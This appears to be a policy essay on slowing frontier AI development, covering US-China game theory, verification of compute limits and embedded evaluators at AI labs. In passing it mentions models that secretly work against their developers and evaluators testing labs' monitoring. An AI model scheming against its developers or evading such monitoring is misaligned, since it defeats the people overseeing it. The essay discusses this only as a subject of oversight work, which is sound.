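Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate hard for an international slowdown. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that a new campaign called Team Human also demands an international agreement to slow AI. Amodei argues that a halt would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He adds that it would delay AI's benefits, which matters to him personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

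Lifland's "pause" and Amodei's "pace" are closer than they sound. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that nobody could build AI safely. They disagree mostly about how long alignment will take. If a year or two of extra work would make the risk very small, Amodei's plan might be enough, provided his measures gained that much time. If alignment takes many years, as Lifland believes, four extra months will make little difference.

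Governments can stop companies from selling AI models. Parekh writes that in June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days. But research is much harder to halt than sales, because outsiders cannot see it.

Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, argued that a careful lab shouldn't stop alone if it thinks AI has, say, an 80% chance of going well if it wins the race and 60% if anyone else does. This leaves out the lab's effect on its rivals. If three labs are equally likely to win, the average chance of a good outcome is about 67% if the careful lab stays in, and 60% if it leaves and the others carry on as before. But leaving would be safer if it slowed the others enough to raise their chance above 67%. In Gan's model, the remaining labs do slow down somewhat. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's race for the lead pushes others to race too, and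 that even the safety standard it wants them to copy is "woefully inadequate".

Other critics suspect that the pledges mainly protect reputations. Under the same post, a commenter called Archimedes asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Others answered that a false announcement would invite whistleblowers and lose trust for very little gain. Those are reasons to doubt that Anthropic lied, but the delay could still have been convenient. Moving more than 100 people is stronger evidence of sincerity, because it takes them away from other work whatever the training schedule was.

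A pledge can help a company's image and still change what the company does. Amodei relies on this when he hopes that recruits will spread Anthropic's safety practices. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want the job, which would mislead rivals about how much the practice matters.

### Which options are joint improvements

Any rule that delays useful AI gives up some speed. It improves both safety and speed only if it prevents a greater delay later, or if what it protects also contributes to speed. Otherwise it is a compromise, though it may be a good one.

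The accord comes closest to a joint improvement, because audits slow labs down only a little. Its safety benefit depends on whether auditors find real faults and whether boards make companies fix them, and nobody outside the companies can force either. If politicians treat the accord as a reason to reject binding rules, as Sacks's reaction suggests they might, safety could end up worse than with no accord.

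Anthropic's training delay may serve both safety and competition through better security. A thief who steals a model's weights gets its capabilities and can remove its safeguards, so better security reduces misuse and also protects the American lead. People who want to beat China have as much reason to want better security as people who fear accidents. Lifland estimates that the delay sets society back by at most a few days of progress, although Anthropic loses more.

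Suppose a serious AI accident would lead governments to shut down frontier development for three years. A waiting period that delays progress by 126 days would then cause no net delay on average if it lowered the chance of such an accident by about 12 percentage points. The 14-day version, which delays progress by 37 days, would need to lower it by about 3 points. A smaller reduction would be enough to justify either wait if the harm done by the accident is also counted.

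A short wait could fail even that lower standard. annawang notes that some problems, such as those involving swarms of agents or long tasks, are harder to find during a short testing period. And if a rule sets only a number of days, the lab may use the model when they run out, whatever the tests found. The wait would then slow research without catching the danger. Letting the wait end only when the model passes would prevent the lab from using a model that had failed. Amodei's proposal goes part of the way by letting a government agency extend the wait substantially, but the agency would need a good enough test to know when to extend it.

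## Cooperating and competing with the same rival

A slowdown of a year or two would use up the American lead in AI unless China slowed down too or the United States found a way to hold Chinese labs back. In his September essay, Amodei asked for both. He called for eventual coordination with authoritarian governments, but he also urged Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). China's commerce ministry took this as confirmation that the United States wants "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei accepts the need for China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead.

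Cooperation and competition make more sense as policies on particular issues than as descriptions of whole relationships, so Xiang's objection is not decisive. Two countries cooperate on an issue when each changes what it does so that both end up better off, and they compete on it when each tries to gain at the other's expense. The United States and China can warn each other about escaped AI agents while their companies compete for the same customers. These policies are consistent, although one may still undermine the other.

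### Three games the two countries could be playing

Suppose each country can either hold back or press on with some issue. The payoffs below are invented, and the American payoff comes first in each pair.

| What the countries do | Zero-sum game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Only the US holds back | −2, 2 | 0, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Only China holds back | 2, −2 | 4, 0 | 3, 0 |
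| Both press on | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

In the zero-sum game, holding back together is no better than pressing on together, so the countries have nothing to negotiate. Rank is zero-sum because only one country can be first. If everything about AI were zero-sum, the United States would be right to refuse any agreement that China wanted.

The prisoner's dilemma also keeps labs from slowing down alone. In it, a promise means little unless cheating has consequences, which can come from future dealings. Suppose each country holds back until the other cheats, then never holds back again. A country that cheats gains 1 point immediately and loses 1 point in every later round, so it comes out ahead only if the chance of another round is below 50%. A government that expects the first superintelligence to settle the contest permanently has little reason to worry about later rounds. "Whoever wins with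 AI wins," Trump told reporters in September, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

The stag hunt takes its name from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, while any of them could catch a hare alone. Mutual restraint is the best outcome for both countries, so neither wants to cheat, but each fears being the only one to hold back. If both hold back, each gets 4, and if both press on, each gets 2. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and its rival gets 3. If the United States thinks China will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 4p on average and pressing on is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so holding back is better when p is above two-thirds. Reassurance alone can therefore produce restraint in a stag hunt, but not in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where a country would press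 on even if it were certain that its rival would hold back.

The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt differ here only in whether a country would rather race ahead alone or have both countries hold back. In the case of an AI slowdown, that preference depends partly on the technology. A government that thinks it could control a superintelligence built in a hurry faces a prisoner's dilemma, while one that expects any hurried project to end in disaster faces a stag hunt. Better evidence about alignment could therefore change which game the governments face without making either less ambitious. But the evidence would have to convince both, because a country that knows its rival will press on does better to press on too.

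### The security dilemma

Cooperation in a stag hunt can fail even between countries that want only to be safe. The political scientist Robert Jervis explained why in his 1978 article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. Many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less secure, and their response can leave everyone worse off. Jervis argued that the danger is greatest when attack is easier than defence and other states cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. When defence is easier and can be recognised as defence, a state can protect itself without alarming others.

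An AI model that finds software flaws looks the same whether its owner means to fix them or exploit them. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, called the American lead in AI the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. China's commerce ministry sees the pursuit of that lead as a bid for hegemony. Repairing hospital software or protecting a model's weights from theft is easier to recognise as defensive, because it makes a country safer without giving it a new means of attack.

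Jervis also argued that states cooperate more readily when being cheated harms them less. If the payoff for holding back alone in the stag hunt rises from 0 to 1, the United States needs to be only 50% confident, instead of 67%, that China will hold back too. A large lead has this effect because the leader can still be ahead when it discovers that its rival has cheated. Chip controls that widen the lead may therefore make the United States more willing to slow down, but they may also make China less willing, since a joint slowdown would keep it further behind.

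All this assumes that both sides would settle for safety. If one of them wants dominance, the other's restraint only helps it.

### What rivals can safely share

Cooperation can also give away things that a country would rather keep. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, identify four risks of working with a rival on safety research:

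1. It may advance AI capabilities worldwide, because some safety methods, such as RLHF, also make models more useful.
2. It may advance the rival's capabilities in particular, which matters most to the country in the lead.
3. It may expose secrets. To estimate the harm that AI could do to a country's digital infrastructure, for example, researchers may need to know that infrastructure in depth.
4. It may give the rival an opportunity to do harm, such as planting a backdoor in shared software.

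Bucknall and colleagues assess four areas of research against these risks. They judge verification and protocols easier to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations.

| Area | What makes it safer or riskier | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification (checking claims about AI systems) | Confirming a claim rarely reveals a new capability | Inspectors could learn about a data centre's security |
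| Protocols (shared standards and best practices) | They mostly record what both sides already know | A country could push standards that favour its own companies |
| Infrastructure (shared computing power and software) | The same tools can help build more capable models | A partner could tamper with the system or misuse it |
| Evaluations (tests of capability and safety) | Methods for drawing out a model's best performance can also improve it | Tests of hacking skill could expose secrets |

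Joint evaluations of dangerous skills are risky because testers must get the model's best performance to know what it can do. Telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, and developers have since built that instruction into some reasoning models. A good test of a dangerous skill also gives anyone trying to develop the skill a way to measure progress. Joint tests for bias or false statements are much less sensitive, so the choice of topic within an area can matter as much as the choice of area.

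These are expert judgements about technical risk. Bucknall and colleagues leave the specific benefits of each area to later research, and an area might be safe to share partly because sharing it achieves little.

Rivals can share safety knowledge during an arms race, as the United States did in the Cold War. In the early 1960s, it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues, citing the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, say this happened because both countries stood to gain from preventing accidental escalation and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive facts about the weapons.

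AI safeguards are harder to share on those terms. Unlike a lock, which doesn't make a bomb more powerful, training a model to follow instructions makes it a better product. The lock also solved a well-understood problem, whereas nobody has a proven way to control a superintelligence. Private companies own much of what the United States would have to share. The analogy works better for a narrow safeguard that is separate from the model, such as a standard for protecting weights. The lock is not a precedent for slowing down together, since neither country had to build fewer bombs in return for it.

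### Warnings and chips in the autumn of 2026

The American government tried to keep safety talks separate from chip controls. On 20 September, Bessent proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the talks excluded export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, the subject Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen.

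Chinese President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that week. Afterwards, both governments said they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

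On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. In Bucknall and colleagues' terms, this could be a fairly safe exchange of protocols or a riskier exchange of evaluation methods, depending on how much detail the testers shared. IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio was more cautious the same day, saying officials had talked at a technical level but had nothing to announce.

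Six days later, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) describes a rule requiring licences to ship advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, which the department considered likely routes for diverting them illegally to China. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the measures departed from what the two leaders had agreed.

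Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that both wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. This goes further than a November 2024 agreement, in which the two countries promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But the new agreement is less precise, because Bessent referred at one point to "any military decisions" and at another to major military operations. A rule covering every decision would be far stricter than one covering only the launch of a major operation.

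The dialogue planned for November had produced little in public. AsiaOne's account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions neither a separate session nor an exchange of testing methods. Two days before the meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Without a shared definition of a serious incident, each government could keep quiet about an embarrassing failure and still claim to have kept its word.

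Another dispute concerns distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled leading American ones, OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Distillation is common, but OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' outputs to build competing models.

The United States would lose less of its lead by slowing down if Chinese labs depend heavily on copying American models through distillation, because they would then slow down too. If distillation is a minor factor, Chinese labs can keep closing the gap.

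### Whether the issues can be kept apart

Bessent said that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition and that the contest for AI supremacy would not affect it. The timing gives him some support, since Xi endorsed the principle three days after the new chip rule. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) draws on a 2020 study by Casier, which found that trade, energy and educational ties between the European Union and Russia could remain cooperative while their security relations deteriorated. Max suggests that technical cooperation on AI could similarly coexist with great-power competition.

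The European example became less reassuring after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when the European Union banned most Russian oil and sharply reduced its gas imports. Max notes that conflict usually spreads from security to trade through deliberate political decisions, such as sanctions. Trade and security therefore stay separate only as long as leaders on both sides choose to keep them separate. Chinese and American officials could easily end that separation, because they held their September dialogue on AI within their economic and trade talks, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports.

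The agreements that survived the chip dispute also required little of either country, since neither has to train a weaker model to send a warning or keep a human in charge of a military operation. But a joint slowdown would restrain the capabilities they are competing over, so they couldn't keep it separate from that competition the way they can with warnings.

Beijing's response is some evidence that chip controls spoil safety talks. China's foreign and commerce ministries both treated the November rule as a breach of what the leaders had agreed, and Chinese researchers had already described Amodei's plan as containment. But public anger is also a bargaining tactic, and the meeting still took place. The controls may have limited what the leaders were willing to promise, but this is hard to establish because Trump had his own reasons for promising little. On the day of the meeting, he said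 he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it.

Rivalry can also motivate cooperation. Bucknall and colleagues point out that rivals cooperate to reduce uncertainty and the risk of unintended escalation. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. Governments that trusted each other completely would have less use for such flights. Bessent gave a similar reason for the incident channel, saying it would bring more transparency between the world's top two AI powers. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy scholar at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI for global competition makes aggressive joint action very difficult. Rivalry may therefore encourage the two countries to warn each other of incidents while making a slowdown harder.

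Keeping chips out of the talks protects small agreements but may prevent a larger one. Suppose relaxing chip controls would benefit China by 4 units and harm the United States by 3, while a joint limit on the most dangerous training would benefit the United States by 5 and harm China by 2. Each country would lose from one of these measures alone, but both would gain 2 units from a deal that included both.

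| Proposal | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Relax chip controls | −3 | +4 |
| Limit dangerous training | +5 | −2 |
| Do both | +2 | +2 |

Each proposal would fail alone because one country would reject it, but both countries would gain from the package. An incident channel worth 1 to each side would pass by itself, but tying it to relaxed chip controls would leave the United States with −2, so it would reject the deal. Greer's exclusion of chips therefore made sense for the channel, but the same policy would rule out offering relaxed chip controls in exchange for a slowdown.

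China may not value the chips highly enough to make that trade. AsiaOne reports that Bessent had seen few Chinese orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence, because China is trying to build its own. He also thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind, which would make better American chips a more attractive offer. If relaxed controls were worth less than 2 to China, the package would fail. The United States would also take the greater risk, because China could later use the chips to break the training limit and the United States could not take them back.

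## How verification lets rivals limit some things and compete on others

The United States would take less risk in trading chips to China for a limit on AI training if it could check that China was keeping the limit. Verification means checking, through inspections, records or technical means, that a party is doing what it promised. The limit has to be on something outsiders can observe, such as the number of chips used in one training run. Each country declares what it has, and inspectors compare the declaration with what they find in person or with instruments. A country that catches its rival cheating can resume its own work before it falls far behind. It can therefore accept the limit without relying on trust, and still compete on everything outside it, such as chip design and the price of AI services.

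Early warning also reduces the harm a country suffers if its rival cheats, so in a stag hunt the country needs less confidence that its rival will cooperate before it holds back. Secrecy has the opposite effect, which is why hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

### When cheating stops paying

Reassurance isn't enough in a prisoner's dilemma, where each country would cheat if it could get away with it. Suppose cheating brings a gain g if nobody notices and a net loss L if inspectors detect it, which they do with probability q. On average, cheating is worth (1 − q)g − qL. This is negative, so cheating does not pay, when

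q > g/(g + L)

If the gain g is 10 and the loss L is 40, the threshold detection rate is 10/50, or 20%. Inspectors could miss almost 80% of violations and still deter cheating, because the loss is four times the gain. But L has to be the net loss. If a cheat suffers a penalty of 40 but keeps the 10 it gained, L is 30 and the threshold rises to 25%.

False alarms also raise the share of violations that inspectors must catch to deter cheating, because they make honesty less rewarding. If an honest country has a 5% chance of suffering the same loss of 40 by mistake, it loses 2 on average, and inspectors must catch 24% of real violations to make cheating the worse choice.

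Detection also has to lead to a response. A government that values an agreement may overlook a breach to preserve it. If it acts on only half the violations it finds, it must find 40% of all violations to have the same effect as finding 20% and always acting. Governments may also leave their inspection powers unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention authorises "challenge inspections", which one member can demand at a site in another, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that nobody has ever carried one out.

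Repeated inspections can make up for weak ones. If each has an independent 5% chance of exposing a continuing violation, the chance that at least one of n inspections exposes it is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. Four inspections give 18.5% and five give 22.6%, so it takes five to pass the 20% threshold. But if the inspections share a blind spot, they aren't independent, and a violation that the first one misses will probably also be missed by the fifth.

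The condition becomes much harder to meet if cheating could bring decisive superiority, such as sole control of a superintelligence. With g at 1,000 and L still at 40, the threshold is 96%. Only detection before the project succeeds counts, because nobody could punish the winner afterwards. Twelve monthly inspections, each with a 20% chance of detecting cheating, would catch a year-long project 93% of the time, just short of the threshold. They would catch a three-month project only 49% of the time. Negotiators can gain time by setting the limit well below the dangerous level, so that a country that breaks the limit still has much work to do before reaching that level.

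### Why arms control is rare

Inspection can itself create a security risk, even when high stakes seem to call for more of it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) ask why rivals seldom negotiate limits on arms, even though doing so could save them money. They argue that the main obstacle is monitoring, which must reveal enough about a state's weapons to show compliance, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. An inspector who can confirm that a base holds no forbidden missiles may also learn how to attack the base.

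Combined with the detection formula, this argument implies that agreements are hardest to reach where countries would gain most from cheating. Suppose a limit is worth 10 to each country, and inspections that catch violations with probability q expose secrets worth 30q. At the 20% threshold, the exposed secrets are worth 6, so the agreement is worthwhile. At 96%, they are worth almost 29, and neither country would sign unless the limit had become far more valuable.

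Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the disputes over Iraq's weapons after the Gulf War, in the arms races between the world wars and in the Cold War. In an appendix, they show that their main results hold when both sides can arm instead of only one.

The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, but let both modernise and replace their weapons within the limits. Inspectors could choose a missile at a base and count the warheads on it. Covers hid the warheads' design, so inspectors could confirm the number without learning much about the technology. Both countries went on developing new missiles and submarines.

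The rivals also kept competing in weapons the treaty didn't cover. According to *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, from the Washington defence think tank CSBA, some experts wanted only a short extension in 2021, on condition that Russia negotiate over its shorter-range nuclear weapons and the exotic new ones President Putin had announced. The Biden administration extended the treaty for five years without conditions.

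New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. When Russia suspended its participation in 2023, Putin said it was absurd to admit American inspectors while the West was helping Ukraine strike Russian bomber bases. His objection fits Coe and Vaynman's argument, since what inspectors learn at a base is more useful to an adversary during a war. But it could equally have been a pretext, because relations had collapsed and Russia had other reasons to retaliate.

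Rivals can also use limits to compete. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) shows that the Nixon administration sought advantage over the Soviet Union as well as stability when it negotiated the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that both superpowers used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance. An AI agreement could attract Washington and Beijing for similar reasons, though other countries might like it less.

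### What outsiders could check about AI

Inspectors cannot count AI capabilities as they count nuclear warheads, so most proposals limit computing power, which needs specialised chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and divides verification into three tasks: making sure that monitored data centres obey the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared.

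| Method | What it can show | What it reveals | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Where its owner keeps it | Optional software exists |
| Records of computing use | Whether a declared training run matches its description | Code, data and methods, to whoever checks | Protocols exist on paper |
| On-site inspection | Whether chips in a known data centre are off or doing permitted work | The site's layout and security | Nuclear inspectors use similar methods |
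| Cryptographic proofs | Which model produced an answer | Very little about the model | Costly prototype |

A location check can rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip sends back a reply signed with its built-in key. No signal travels faster than about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 5 milliseconds must be within 750 kilometres of the server. Seven of the eight proposals include a registry of chip locations. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software to indicate which country a chip is operating in.

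These checks could permit sales that a government would otherwise ban. Suppose the United States gains 1 unit from each chip that stays with an honest foreign buyer and loses 9 from each chip that ends up in China. Selling is worthwhile only if fewer than 10% of the chips end up in China. If 20% do, a ban is better, even though it also blocks sales to the honest buyers of the other 80%. If location checks cut the share to 5%, the government can allow the sales and gain an average of half a unit per chip. Regulators could, for example, make location reporting a condition of the licences that the November 2026 rule requires.

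A location check does not show who is using the chip or for what, so it cannot enforce a limit on training or on remote access. Offline licensing, another proposed measure, comes closer to answering the worry that the United States could not take chips back. The chip does only a fixed amount of work before it needs a new licence, and the seller can refuse to renew it if the buyer breaks the agreement. But as Coe and Vaynman's argument predicts, a measure that reassures the seller can look like a threat to the buyer. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in its H20 chip and cited American calls for location tracking.

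Records of computing use come closer to showing what chips are doing. A developer declares a training run and saves copies of the model during training. A checker then reruns randomly chosen segments to see whether each one reproduces the next saved copy. If 10 of 100 segments don't match the declaration, rerunning three gives a 27% chance of finding at least one mismatch. That would be enough to deter cheating in the first example above, but not where cheating could bring decisive superiority. The checker needs the developer's data and code for those segments. Koopmanschap and Barten describe proof-of-training protocols, which confirm what a developer ran while protecting its privacy, but only four of the eight proposals include them.

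*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, proposes a cruder rule. Chips could keep running existing AI services if inspectors could confirm that nobody was using them for prohibited training. Otherwise, the owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off. This solves part of the secrecy problem, because an idle chip isn't running anything secret that an inspection could expose, but the owner loses the use of it. Better monitoring would let more chips stay on, which gives companies that sell AI services a commercial reason to want it.

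Tracking new chips looks feasible because few companies make them. TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists ways to use these bottlenecks, including inspecting factories and documenting every transfer of a chip along the supply chain.

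Existing chips are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings for only 15%. Epoch looked only for large sites, so a full search would find more. Satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A limit on training runs that need 100,000 chips is therefore much easier to verify than one on runs that need 1,000. If better methods let developers reach dangerous capabilities with fewer chips, Koopmanschap and Barten expect locating existing chips to be the first verification task to become intractable. They assess only technical feasibility, so a method they consider feasible may still fail for legal or political reasons.

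Cryptographic proofs reveal the least. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system released in November. A company first commits to a particular model, then attaches to an answer a mathematical proof that this model produced it. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the model's weights. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times. A company could not prove every answer with that overhead, but proving one in a thousand, chosen at random afterwards, would add less than 10% to its total computation.

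Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with pacing rules. Under a waiting period, for example, a lab could prove that a piece of research used the previous model. But the proofs cover only the answers that somebody checks, so the lab could not use them to show that nobody was using the new model for something else. Verifying that would require inspectors or computing records.

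### Evaluators inside the labs

American labs face a similar problem with one another. Each would find it easier to slow down if it knew the others had slowed down too, but none wants to show its rivals how it trains models. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company, see its confidential information and publish conclusions about it. In September 2026 Amodei called them the key step in making any promise to pace development verifiable, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks.

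Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic explained that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Boero (2026) writes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot veto their reports, but according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

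A report three weeks later showed how much that exception can cover. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, which a rival would want to know before agreeing to a speed limit. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and describe which important evidence was missing.

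Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain. Still, the public learned more than it would have from an earlier exercise. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies supplied internal models and confidential information, then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose.

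OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. Each assessor has a narrower job than METR has at Anthropic.

- Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run and test the company's monitoring.
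- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can also request redactions of non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a board committee will receive the full report. A public report under these terms therefore could not confirm that OpenAI had kept to a waiting period of the kind Amodei proposes, because that period governs a model's use inside the company.

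Apollo's terms cover conversations as well as documents. Apollo says, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, that it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments but argues they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

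Other critics doubt that evaluators can constrain a company at all. A month before METR's team started, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is socially close to the labs and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reports wider doubts about the field's independence and the state of its science. Anthropic conceded in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay them.

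The detection formula shows why authority matters. Good access makes evaluators more likely to detect a broken promise, but the company then suffers mostly embarrassment, and it can end a voluntary arrangement. If a lab gains 10 by breaking a promise and loses only 2 if exposed, evaluators would have to catch 83% of violations to deter it. If a penalty raised the loss to 40, they would need to catch 20%. A law could set such a penalty and also stop a lab from ending its evaluators' access.

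## Does regulation slow innovation?

A law that made labs keep their safety promises would meet the familiar objection that regulation could stifle innovation. *Top AI companies call for safety measures* (Revell, 2026) reported this warning from critics in September 2026. The warning may be true of only some rules. Even where a rule does reduce the amount of innovation, critics may overlook a change in its direction.

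The design of a regulation can affect both how much innovation follows and how useful it is, as American rules on sulphur dioxide show. Before 1990, many new coal plants had to install scrubbers that removed 90% of the sulphur dioxide from their smoke. David Popp found in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (2003) that inventors then made scrubbers cheaper to run, but had little reason to make them remove more. After Congress let plants trade permits to emit sulphur dioxide, inventors patented fewer scrubber designs, but the new designs removed more of it.

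Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) note that both market incentives and regulation steer technology. They also argue that companies usually have too little incentive to innovate, and that overly strong AI rules would make this worse and discourage experiments. That is a good reason to protect useful AI from clumsy rules, but a weaker objection to a rule against a dangerous capability, because such a rule is meant to reduce innovation of that kind.

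### Three premises about winning a race

The law professor Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, examines the claim that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He argues that it depends on three premises:

1. A burst of unregulated speed produces a lasting lead.
2. Safety rules cost enough speed to matter in the race.
3. Arriving first adds more to national security than the missing safeguards take away.

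Abiri counters the first by pointing out that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on Chatbot Arena shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Later reports also describe small gaps. Caixin Global (2026) cites a gap of 2.7% from Stanford's 2026 AI Index. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of 6% for June, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year. In July, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) described a new model from Beijing's Moonshot AI as having "all but erased" the American lead, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3% in October.

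The American lead looks sturdier when measured in time. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. In May 2026 CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, put China's DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* a possible lag of up to nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation took effect.

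The percentages are hard to interpret because they depend on each test's scale. On Chatbot Arena, people vote between two anonymous answers, and the site turns the votes into ratings. If the leader is rated 1,400, a 1.7% lead is 24 points, which means it would win about 53% of votes against the runner-up. With a 9.3% lead, it would win about 68%. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink both percentages, even though the votes would be the same. A lag in months is easier to compare with the delay a rule might cause.

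Abiri is right that an advantage in any particular capability does not last long. But Epoch AI also finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. The United States has kept its lead by continuing to advance, so a rule that slowed it down could still erase that lead.

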